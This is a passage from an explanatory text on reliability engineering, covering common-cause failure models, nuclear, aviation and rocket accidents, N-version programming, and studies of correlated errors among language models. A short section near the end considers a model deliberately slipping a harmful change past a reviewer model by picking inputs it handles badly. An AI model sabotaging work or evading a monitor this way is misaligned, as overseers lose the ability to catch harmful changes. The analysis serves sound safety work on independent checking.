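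Even a proper fault-tree analysis would probably have underestimated the space shuttle's risk. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, estimate that a detailed assessment just before the Challenger flight would have put the risk at roughly 1 in 50. That is far better than the official figure, but only about a fifth of the actual risk. The tree would have included the events that destroyed Challenger and Columbia. Engineers knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated how likely these were to cause a disaster.

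The same paper finds a similar gap for nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation, but there have been three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 years, which is about four times the predicted rate. The prediction was per reactor and three reactors melted at Fukushima, so the actual rate is arguably closer to seven times the predicted one. New rockets also do worse than expected. Benjamin and colleagues found that 28 percent of the first few launches of 19 rocket systems failed, compared with 7 percent of all their launches. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that risk assessments usually describe a mature rocket, after testing and flight have removed many of the early causes of failure.

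Agreement with the flight record can also be misleading. Hamlin and colleagues say that their 2009 estimate of 1 in 85, with a 90 percent range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59, agrees closely with the two losses in 129 flights up to then. But the estimate describes the shuttle as it was in 2009, after two rounds of safety improvements, while the record averages 28 years in which the risk changed greatly. Since both losses also shaped the model, the match is weak evidence of how well the model would have predicted them.

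An importance measure can partly make up for a bad estimate. With the joint failure rated at 1 in 100,000, Fussell-Vesely importance would have placed the booster joints far down the list of things to fix. Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth would have placed them near the top, because both measure the effect of the joint failing, regardless of how likely that failure is thought to be.

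## Common-cause failure

Each joint in the space shuttle's boosters had two O-rings, and the second was supposed to hold back the hot gas if the first did not. On the morning of the Challenger launch, near-freezing weather had stiffened both. Engineers call the failure of several parts from one shared cause a common-cause failure. It defeats redundancy because a single event causes both of the failures that are inputs to an AND gate.

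### A cause and a coupling factor

A common-cause failure has a root cause, which explains why a part failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why other parts failed too. If damp air burns out the motors of two pumps, the damp is the root cause, and the coupling factor is whatever exposed both pumps to it, such as a shared room. A shared design, maintenance crew or supplier can couple parts in different buildings. At Buncefield, a shared contractor coupled the gauge and the switch.

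Engineers can reduce common-cause failures by removing the cause or by weakening the coupling that exposes several components to it. If two pumps share a damp room, a dehumidifier removes the damp but doesn't protect them from other hazards. Moving one pump to another building also protects it from a fire in the first building, even if nobody has thought about fires.

In a cascade, by contrast, one failure causes the next. Suppose two pumps share a load that is too heavy for either alone. If one fails, the other takes the full load and burns out. Bigger pumps would prevent this, but they would not stop a damp room from disabling both.

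The valve that served both pumps in an earlier example is a different case, because it is a shared component that already had its own basic event and probability in the fault tree. An analyst who also allowed for it in an estimate of common-cause failures would count it twice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a database of common-cause failures with rules meant to prevent this. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) says the database includes an event only if the parts belong to the same system at the same plant and fail or degrade close together in time, from a single cause that could affect the whole group. The database excludes failures caused by equipment outside the parts themselves, such as a dead power supply.

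Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, apply the same distinction to digital control systems. A common-cause failure in the usual sense occurs when redundant copies of the control software fail together. People often also use the term when one controller's failure disables several pumps and valves, but the analyst should draw that dependence in the tree.

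### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to put a number on common-cause failure is the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a part's failures that also disable its redundant partners. Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, introduced it in the mid-1970s. If a unit fails with probability p, the model splits this into a shared part, βp, and a separate part, (1 − β)p. For two redundant units,

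P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Suppose each unit fails with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, both units fail one time in a million. If β is 0.1, a shared cause makes both units fail with probability 0.0001, and each unit fails separately with probability 0.0009.

```
                 Both units fail
                        |
                      [ OR ]
                        |
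            +-----------+-----------+
            |                       |
      Shared cause           Units fail
      disables both          separately
        0.0001                      |
                                 [ AND ]
                                    |
                             +------+------+
                             |             |
                          Unit 1        Unit 2
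                          0.0009        0.0009
```

The AND gate contributes 0.0009², or less than one in a million, so the total is about 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. This is a hundred times what it would be if the failures were independent. In cut-set terms, the shared cause adds a single point of failure to a system that seemed to have none.

In the beta-factor model, adding a third unit lowers the failure probability by less than 1 percent, because it reduces the independent part from 0.0009² to 0.0009³ but leaves the shared part at 0.0001. If the units were fully independent, all three would fail only one time in a billion. Redundancy can never reduce the failure probability by more than a factor of 1/β, which here is ten, however many units the designer adds. Halving β would help far more than doubling the number of units.

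In the earlier comparison of shutdown systems, a pair of channels failed to act about twenty times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. A beta factor of only 2 percent is enough to produce that gap.

### What a third unit is really worth

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every unit in the group. This is reasonable for a flood but not for a batch of bad bearings, which might have gone into only two of three pumps. The multiple-Greek-letter model adds a parameter for each further unit. With three units, β is the probability that a unit's failure is shared with at least one other, and γ is the probability that a shared failure extends to the third. If each unit fails with probability p, all three fail from a shared cause with probability βγp. When p is 0.001, β is 0.1 and γ is 0.5, this is 0.00005, half the risk with two units. The beta-factor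 model is the special case in which γ is one.

These parameters are awkward to estimate, because each is a fraction of a fraction. Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu proposed the alpha-factor model in 1987 partly for this reason. It needs only a count of failure events, sorted by the number of parts that failed in each:

αₖ = (events in which exactly k parts failed) / (all failure events).

The NRC's analysts use this model. Their average values for groups of three, from US reactors in 1997–2015, are about 0.981 for α₁, 0.0144 for α₂ and 0.0047 for α₃. In a thousand failure events, about 981 involve one part, 14 involve two and 5 involve all three. Those events include roughly 1,024 part failures, about 14 of which (3 × 4.7) occur when all three parts fail. So when a part fails, the other two fail with it about 1.4 percent of the time.

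The table uses these averages to show how much extra units help when each unit fails with probability 0.001 and technicians test them all at the same time. Each figure is the number of times all the units fail together in a million demands.

| Number of units | Independent failures | β = 0.1 | NRC averages, 1997–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 101 | 41 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 100 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 100 | 10 |

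Based on the observed averages, a third unit makes total failure about three times less likely. That is a much larger reduction than the beta-factor model predicts, but if failures were independent, the reduction would be a factor of a thousand. A fourth unit gives little further reduction.

An alpha factor is easy to misread as a beta factor. For a pair of parts, the NRC average for α₂ is 0.0205, meaning that about 2 percent of failure *events* disable both. Each of those events counts as a failure of both parts, so about 4 percent of each *part's* failures are shared, and β is about 0.04. The two measures coincide only if technicians test the parts at different times and check the partner whenever one fails, because every test of either part is then a chance to discover a shared failure. The 0.02 figure is also conditional on a failure having occurred. Ma and Kvarfordt omit this condition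 when they describe it as the probability that both parts fail simultaneously from a shared cause. The probability of that on any given demand is far smaller.

### Where the numbers come from

The NRC's database draws on US plants' reports of equipment failures and goes back to 1980. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has run the International Common-cause Data Exchange since 1998, so that countries can pool data on events too rare for any of them to study alone.

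The values vary widely by type of equipment. Ma and Kvarfordt put α₂ at 0.011 for motor-driven pumps that fail to start, based on four common-cause events and about 340 independent failures in 2006–2020. The highest value, 0.153, is for travelling screens clogged by extreme conditions. These moving filters keep debris out of a plant's cooling-water intake, and the high value is unsurprising because they stand side by side in the same water.

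Analysts have to use judgement even when counting failures. A common-cause event may leave three valves sticky without stopping any completely. The analyst then counts it in fractions, for example as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double and 0.01 of a triple.

Common-cause failures have become much rarer. The database has 164 of them for 1997–2001 and 13 for 2017–2020, a period one year shorter. "Complete" events, in which every part of the group failed outright, fell from 25 to 2. The average α₂ for a pair also halved, from 0.041 in data from 1991–2005 to 0.0205 in data from 1997–2015. The falling counts alone would not show that redundancy has become more trustworthy, because α₂ is a ratio and would have stayed the same if single failures had fallen equally fast.

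This success makes the next estimates harder. The NRC planned to update its figures in 2026 with data for 2011–2025, but Ma and colleagues warn that there may soon be too few events for the present method to produce meaningful estimates.

Ma and colleagues also describe a version of the model that splits the alpha factors by cause. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the overall α₂ is 0.0107, but it is 0.035 for environmental causes, 0.019 for human error and 0.015 for design faults. If heat or debris stopped one pump, the chance that it also disabled the other is therefore about three times what an engineer would estimate from the overall α₂. This helps in judging an actual incident, where the cause is known. But the NRC's cause categories often fit real incidents badly, and each category mixes data from dissimilar equipment, so for now they prefer to split the starting estimates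 by type of component.

### Browns Ferry, 1975

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall below the control room. The flame set fire to the foam that sealed the gap while two reactors were running. The fire spread along the cables into the reactor building and burned for about seven hours. The NRC's special review group reported in 1976 that the fire had damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them important to safety.

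Reactor 1 had several emergency cooling systems, some for high pressure and some for low, with more than one pump for most tasks. The pumps were in working order, but the fire had destroyed the cables that powered and controlled them, so all these systems became unavailable. Operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure and supplied water with a condensate pump, which was ordinary operating equipment. When they later lost control of the relief valves, the pressure rose too high for this pump, and for some hours the reactor depended on the small flow from a pump meant for the control rods. The core stayed covered with water and nobody was seriously hurt.

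The root cause was the fire, and the coupling factor was the cables' shared route. The draft of the Reactor Safety Study, released the previous year, had hardly considered fire and had in effect set its risk at zero. The final version, released seven months after the accident, roughly estimated that fires like this one added about a fifth to the risk of a core melt from all other causes.

### United Airlines Flight 232, 1989

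The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 had three hydraulic systems, each normally powered by a different engine. These systems moved all the main flight controls, which the pilots could not move by hand. One system was enough to fly the aircraft.

On 19 July 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart over Iowa. A manufacturing flaw in the titanium had started a crack that inspectors missed. The breakup disabled the hydraulic system powered by that engine, and fragments cut the lines of the other two systems where they ran through the tail. All three systems lost their fluid, so the crew, helped by an off-duty instructor, steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, where the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died.

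The three systems had separate pumps and separate fluid, so a leak in one could not drain another, but all three had lines in the tail, where a single event could damage them together. The NTSB's 1990 report says that the manufacturer, the FAA and the airline had considered a loss of all three so unlikely that pilots needed no procedure for it. Yet in 1985 a Boeing 747 had lost all four of its hydraulic systems when a pressure bulkhead burst in the tail, killing 520 people. After Sioux City, the FAA required a valve on the DC-10 that would shut off part of one hydraulic system if its lines in the tail were cut, leaving enough fluid for some control. This was far cheaper than rerouting the lines.

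### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

The Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast had six reactors and 13 emergency diesel generators. When an earthquake cut off outside power on 11 March 2011, the available generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the site, where the ground around the first four reactors was 10 metres above sea level. Twelve of the generators stopped supplying power. The flood also disabled the batteries that ran the instruments and controls at reactors 1 and 2. The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted over the next few days.

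Most of the generators were in basements and needed seawater for cooling. Three newer ones were air-cooled and stood higher up. All three still worked after the flood, but the water had flooded the electrical switchgear that connected two of them to their reactors. Only the third, at reactor 6, kept supplying power, and operators used it to save reactors 5 and 6. The plant had two kinds of generator in several buildings, but most of this diversity was useless because the switchgear was low down.

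The plant's owner, TEPCO, had designed it for a tsunami of 3.1 metres and raised this to about 6 metres by 2009. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a possible earthquake further along the coast could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres, but it treated the result as provisional and did not build defences against such a wave. Japan's parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made, because the company and its regulators had known of the danger and put off acting on it. The plant's probabilistic risk assessments should have shown the importance of flooding as a shared cause of failure, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report found that they had not properly covered it.

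### Separation, diversity and staggered maintenance

Separation means putting redundant parts far enough apart that one event cannot reach them all. After the Browns Ferry fire, the NRC required plants to separate the cables of redundant equipment needed for a safe shutdown with a wall that could withstand three hours of fire, or to use one of a few alternatives. One was a 20-foot gap with nothing flammable in it, together with fire detectors and sprinklers. Rebuilding existing plants this way was expensive and could introduce new shared weaknesses. Many plants wrapped their cables in the same fire-resistant material, Thermo-Lag, which failed fire tests in the early 1990s.

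Separating components does not protect them against a shared design fault, and the distance needed depends on the hazard. Twenty feet may be enough for a cable fire, but the Fukushima site was too small for distance alone to protect against the tsunami. Placing equipment higher would have helped more than placing it farther apart.

Diversity means using parts that work differently or come from different makers. The owner then needs two sets of spares, manuals and training, and gains experience with each type more slowly. The second type may also be less reliable. This can still be a good bargain. Take the pair of identical units above, which both fail with probability 0.0001, and replace one with a different model that fails ten times as often, with probability 0.01. If this reduces the shared failures from 0.0001 to 0.00001, the probability that both fail is

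0.00001 + 0.00099 × 0.00999 ≈ 0.00002,

which is five times better than before. But if the two models still depend on the same low-lying switchgear, the shared part may remain at 0.0001, and the worse unit then makes the pair slightly worse. How much diversity reduces the shared part is an empirical matter, and for separately written software or separately trained AI models the answer is far from obvious.

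Staggered maintenance means working on redundant parts at different times, preferably with different people. On 5 May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines TriStar flying from Miami to Nassau lost oil from all three engines. Mechanics had just replaced a part in each engine and had left the oil seals off all three. The crew restarted one engine and landed safely. If the airline had serviced the engines at different times, only one would have leaked at first, and the airline would have learned of the mistake before servicing the others. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft on long ocean routes now generally avoid having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines during the same maintenance visit.

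Staggered tests also find shared faults sooner. If technicians test both parts on the same day each year, a fault that disables both stays hidden for six months on average. If they test the parts six months apart, the average falls to three months, provided that they check the other part whenever they find a fault in one. Staggering requires more visits, more staff and a more complicated schedule, but no change to the equipment.

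Judging by the database, maintenance is the best place to start. Ma and Kvarfordt report that changes to maintenance programmes were the leading defence in 1997–2020, both for all common-cause events and for complete ones. Physical barriers were not among the top four, but this is weak evidence that they are unimportant, because the plants had spent years under the fire rules that followed Browns Ferry and the database does not include events that their walls prevented.

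### The objection that a beta factor conceals ignorance

A beta factor gives the probability that redundant parts fail together but not the cause, so it doesn't show an engineer what to fix. Critics add that a generic value is the same for a plant that has separated its pumps and one that has not. The estimates can also rest on less evidence than they appear to. In their first edition, Ma and Kvarfordt estimated α₂ for the turbine-driven pumps of one backup cooling system at 0.0057, from about 60 single failures and no shared ones. But most of the plants turned out to have only one such pump, so no shared failure was possible there. Excluding them left five plants with no failures of either kind, and the estimate rose to 0.0205. This was the average for all equipment, which the method uses as its starting point, so the new figure contained no information about these pumps.

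The usual reply is that leaving β out is also a guess, because it amounts to assuming that β is zero. For two units that each fail with probability 0.001, any β between 0.01 and 0.1 gives a joint failure probability between about 0.00001 and 0.0001, compared with 0.000001 when β is left out. If the true β lies somewhere in that range, an estimate using any value from the range will be off by a smaller factor than one that leaves β out.

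This reply is right, but it only shows that zero is a bad estimate. The NRC accepts that uncertainty in its common-cause modelling could also lead it to overstate the danger in some cases. The data come from failures within single reactors, and Ma and colleagues report a concern that using them for equipment at two neighbouring reactors would be too pessimistic, since the coupling between reactors is probably weaker in most cases. That seems plausible for a maintenance error, but at Fukushima the coupling between reactors 1 to 4 was nearly total.

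Accidents like these three also fit the database's counting rules badly. At Browns Ferry the pumps failed because other equipment, the cables, had burned. Flight 232 lost its hydraulic systems because a fan disk broke apart, and the flood at Fukushima spread across systems and reactors. So a beta factor estimated from the database covers smaller shared causes that nobody has listed, such as a bad batch of bearings. An analyst still has to look for fires, floods and flying debris and add them to the tree.

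Suppose a coastal plant loses outside power once in 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails with probability 0.02. Suppose also that 5% of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both (β = 0.05). These numbers are invented. The probability that both generators fail is then 0.00136, so the plant loses all power about once in 15,000 years. Doubling β shortens this to about 8,600 years. But if a flood that cuts outside power and disables both generators comes once in 1,000 years, the plant loses all power about once in 940 years. The analyst finds this only by adding the flood to the tree, and the result then depends mostly on the estimate of how often such a flood comes.

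## Do independently made versions fail independently?

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off on 4 June 1996 with two inertial reference systems, one in use and one as a backup, to measure its orientation and movement. Both failed at the same time, according to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the official inquiry. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded at an altitude of about 3,700 metres.

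Both units ran the same software, carried over from Ariane 4. Part of it converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format with a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 4 never reached that limit, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. The conversion failed in the backup and, less than a tenth of a second later, in the active unit. The specification required each unit to shut down after such an error. Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably fine, but here both units had the same software fault. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) criticized the project's "bias towards the mitigation of random failure".

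A second team writing its own program for the backup might have guarded against the overflow, but it would have worked from the same specification, which did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. One accident is not enough to show how much separate programs help, so researchers have run experiments.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed it in 1978 as the software counterpart of triple modular redundancy. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used two for signalling. If the railway's programs disagreed, the signals turned red, which protected against a mistake in one program unless the other made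 the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California, and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, producing 241 results in the process. A program failed a test if any of these results differed from those of a trusted reference program. All 27 passed 200 random tests before the main experiment ran them on a million more.

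Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, we would expect only about 127 such tests, given the programs' individual failure rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Shared teaching does not explain this, because many joint failures involved programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one California program failed on all of them too.

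Some of the shared faults were conceptual. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding, and thought none of the shared faults came from an ambiguous specification.

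Proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of these critics had misdescribed their work. They had already discussed several objections in the original paper: the programmers were students, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and 200 tests might seem too few. They replied that 200 unusual radar events would be a realistic amount of testing in industry, and that their most experienced programmer had made several of the shared mistakes. The objections are reasonable grounds for doubting that the tenfold excess applies elsewhere, but they don't justify assuming that separate development is enough to make failures independent.

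Nor did Knight and Leveson claim that voting was useless. Their published counts show how every possible group of three programs would have performed. A single program failed on 702 tests on average, while at least two members of an average trio failed on about 37. Voting was therefore about 19 times better than relying on one program, although with independent failures the figure would have been about one test. (This counts the vote as lost whenever two programs are wrong, even if they are wrong in different ways.)

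If very reliable programs fail independently, they fail together so rarely that no practical number of tests could confirm the rate. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need, and that the arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

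### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a theory of joint failures in 1985. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, restates it for software that AI models write and check. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the probability that a program written to the specification fails on x. If two teams work separately, their programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

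P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

This is the same equation as for two parts that share one unknown failure probability. Better data could remove the uncertainty in that case, but here the variance comes from real differences between inputs and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that one input in 100 is hard, and that each of two programs fails on a hard input with probability 0.05 and never fails on the others. Each program then fails on 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of all inputs. Both fail on a hard input with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, so both fail on 0.01 × 0.0025 of all inputs, or one in 40,000. The product rule gives 0.0005², or one in four million, which is too low by a factor of 100 even though the programmers never communicated.

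Voting can even make failure more likely. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each program fails on hard inputs 60 percent of the time and never on the others. Each program is then right on 99.94 percent of all inputs. But von Neumann's threshold of one half applies to each input separately, so on the hard inputs a majority of three fails more often than a single program.

In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to programs made by deliberately different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

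P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and then two programs, one made by each method, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. To see how much the methods must differ for this to happen, suppose there are two kinds of hard input, each making up 1 percent of the total. Method A fails on 4 percent of the first kind and 1 percent of the second, method B does the reverse, and neither fails on anything else.

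| Pair of programs | Both fail, per million inputs |
|---|---|
| Two made by method A | 17 |
| One made by each method | 8 |
| Independent failures | 0.25 |

Using both methods halves the number of joint failures but still leaves 32 times as many as independence would give, because the same 2 percent of inputs are harder than the rest for both methods. If A failed only on the first kind of input and B only on the second, the two would never fail together. Deliberate diversity can therefore produce fewer joint failures than independence would, but only if each method has almost none of the other's weaknesses.

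### The same test with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of model, coding tool and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases.

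That excess is a factor of 3.7, compared with a factor of ten in 1986, but the measure counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or twenty, so it doesn't show how many programs fail together. The published figures imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. The main mistake was calculating the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from several companies made it in all three languages. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but they describe this one as a mistake in the programs.

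They also found that voting among three programs reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million, which they take as strong evidence for N-version programming. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average single program failed about 173 times, and a rough calculation suggests that voting would have reduced failures by less than a third.

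One specification with one common mistake is a narrow test. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem. A program, or a majority vote, counted as correct only if it passed every test.

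A single program was correct 88 percent of the time, a vote of three 90 percent and a vote of five 91 percent. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would have improved reliability if the same programs had failed independently. Three-program voting achieved 0.43 of that improvement and five-program voting 0.44. When all the programs came from one model, the figures fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Mixing languages helped a little, and varying the prompt hardly helped at all. Five-program voting with the best pair of models achieved 0.69, but no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was correct 98 percent of the time.

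The independence baseline treats all of a problem's tests as equally hard. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from tests that are hard for every model, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, and some from habits the models share. The gap between one model and several is better evidence of shared habits, because both face the same problems. The researchers inspected about 650 faulty programs and found that programs with different patterns of failure often shared a root cause. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged.

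The study also left out the largest frontier models, and its problems date from 2021, so some may have been in the models' training data. The researchers excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for AI models, so the 0.44 is specific to this selection. They suggest that larger software would probably show even less independence, because contest problems are short and precisely specified. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

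### Wrong answers in common

Comparing two models' answers reveals an error if they give different wrong answers, but not if they give the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, the average was 60 percent, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent. On another set, with 349 models, the average was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random choice.

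Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But a model from Google and one from Writer also gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Using both would have added almost no diversity.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when different companies made them. This seems to conflict with Nogueira and colleagues' finding that stronger models failed less like the others. But Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. When both models are accurate, most of those questions have a very tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. Either would lead good models to the same "wrong" answer even if they had no defect in common.

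In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how often 38 models agreed on wrong answers. They partly corrected for tempting options by using other models' answers to estimate how attractive each option was, and agreement was still above chance. They also estimated how differently two models write by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts together and separately. The least similar pairs had about half the excess agreement of the most similar pairs, so choosing models that write differently might reduce shared errors but would not remove them.

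How often each pair of models fails together does not determine how often a larger group does. Suppose that each of three models fails half the time and that every pair fails together a quarter of the time, as independence requires. If the number of failures is always even, the three never all fail together. If it is always odd, all three fail together a quarter of the time.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. No method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2 percent of problems. Questions that every model gets wrong limit the value of adding more models, much as the beta factor limits the value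 of adding redundant pumps.

The best single model scored 83.6 percent, but simple voting is a poor way to improve on that. In a separate test with 15 models, a vote of three did worse on average than the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When the models were about equally good, however, three different models beat repeated answers from the best one by about 2.7 percentage points.

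With only 17 problems, the 95 percent interval is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. Errors in the answer key or the grading could also make it look as if every model missed a problem. The results also depend on the question format. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, perhaps because some model in a large group will guess correctly. When Chen removed the options, every model failed on the same 10 of the 79 questions that he could fully grade.

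### From wrong answers to other failures

These studies are good evidence against treating two models as independent just because different companies made them. The same doubt applies to alignment techniques that may share weaknesses. But the numbers can't be used to estimate how often two models would both help with a dangerous request or both overlook sabotage. The 0.44 depends on which problems the researchers kept, and the 5.2 percent depends on the format of the questions.

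A model trying to slip a harmful change past a reviewer would also look for a case that the reviewer handles badly, whereas the researchers in these experiments did not choose each input to defeat the particular models that would check the answer. In the earlier example with hard inputs, two programs both fail on one random input in 40,000, but on one in 400 if an adversary always picks a hard input.

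Some of the evidence concerns models that check other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the rest. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Ghanem suggests a similar test for code review, which divides the rate at which a reviewer misses the builder's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws planted from another source. A ratio of one indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates shared blind spots. He notes that nobody has yet measured directly whether models from one family fail together across building, defending and testing software.

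Ghanem also recommends checks that do not rely on a language model, such as formal proofs and conventional code analysers. These can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. But a proof that a program meets its specification cannot catch errors in the specification itself. The specification for Ariane 5's software left out the rocket's trajectory, which a proof would have needed to catch the fault.

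## Systems in which a working part raises the risk

In the fault trees so far, repairing a failed part might prevent the accident or make no difference, but it could never cause the accident. In some other systems it can, because the accident happens only if one part fails while a second part works. Making the second part more reliable may then make the accident more likely.

### Coherent and non-coherent systems

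The exact definition of coherence uses a structure function, written φ, which gives the state of the system for every combination of states of its parts. Let φ be 1 if the system has failed and 0 if it works. The system is coherent if, for every part i and every combination of states of the other parts,

φ(part i has failed) ≥ φ(part i works).

In other words, replacing a failed part with a working one never makes a working system fail. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews, in *Analysis of Non-coherent Fault Trees Using Ternary Decision Diagrams*, give this condition and a second one, that every part must affect the outcome in at least one combination of working and failed parts. The second condition only excludes parts that never affect the top event.

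AND and OR gates preserve coherence, because an extra failure among their inputs can never stop their output from occurring. A NOT gate can break coherence, because its output occurs when its input does not. An exclusive-OR gate can also break it, because its output occurs when exactly one of its two inputs does. This is equivalent to (A and not B) or (B and not A), which contains two NOTs.

The slats on an aircraft's wings can raise the risk of a crash by working. These panels extend from the front edge of each wing so that the aircraft can fly slowly without stalling. On 25 May 1979, an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 during take-off from Chicago and cut hydraulic lines in the left wing. The outer slats on that wing retracted, while those on the right wing stayed extended. The left wing stalled, the aircraft rolled over, and 273 people died. If the top event is "the wings lift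 unequally", the right-hand slats contributed to it by working. If they had retracted too, the wings would have lifted equally, although the aircraft would have needed more speed to stay up.

A minimal cut set lists only failures, so it cannot describe this accident. Analysts instead use prime implicants, which are minimal sets of part states, failed or working, that together cause the top event. The unequal lift has two prime implicants, {left slats retract, right slats stay out} and {right slats retract, left slats stay out}. In a coherent system, the prime implicants are the minimal cut sets.

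### Leaking gas and live power

Suppose a plant can have an accident in two ways. Either gas leaks (A) and live power ignites it, or the power fails (B) and the backup cooling fails too (C).

```
                         Accident
                             |
                          [ OR ]
                             |
               +-------------+-------------+
               |                           |
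       Live power ignites            Plant overheats
          leaking gas                      |
               |                           |
            [ AND ]                     [ AND ]
               |                           |
         +-----+-----+               +-----+-----+
         |           |               |           |
      A: gas     Power is on     B: power    C: backup
      leaks       (not B)          fails      cooling

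fails
```

The top event is (A and not B) or (B and C). Replacing each gate with its inputs, as MOCUS does, gives two prime implicants, {A, not B} and {B, C}, but misses a third, {A, C}. If gas is leaking and the backup cooling has failed, the plant has an accident whether the power is on or off. Sharvia and Papadopoulos call such a set "hidden" in *Non-coherent Modelling in Compositional Fault Tree Analysis* (2008), and find it with the consensus law. Under this law, if X causes the accident when a part works, and Y causes it when the part fails, then X and Y together cause it whether or not the part works.

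The power cannot be both on and off, so the two halves of the tree never occur together and their probabilities add up exactly. If the three failures are independent,

P(accident) = P(A) × (1 − P(B)) + P(B) × P(C).

{A, C} adds nothing to this sum, because every case of it already belongs to one half of the tree or the other.

With P(A) = 0.3, P(C) = 0.1 and a power supply that fails half the time, the accident has probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. If the owner installs a better supply that fails one time in ten, the probability rises by 40 percent, to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28.

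Rearranging the formula shows when this happens:

P(accident) = P(A) + P(B) × (P(C) − P(A)).

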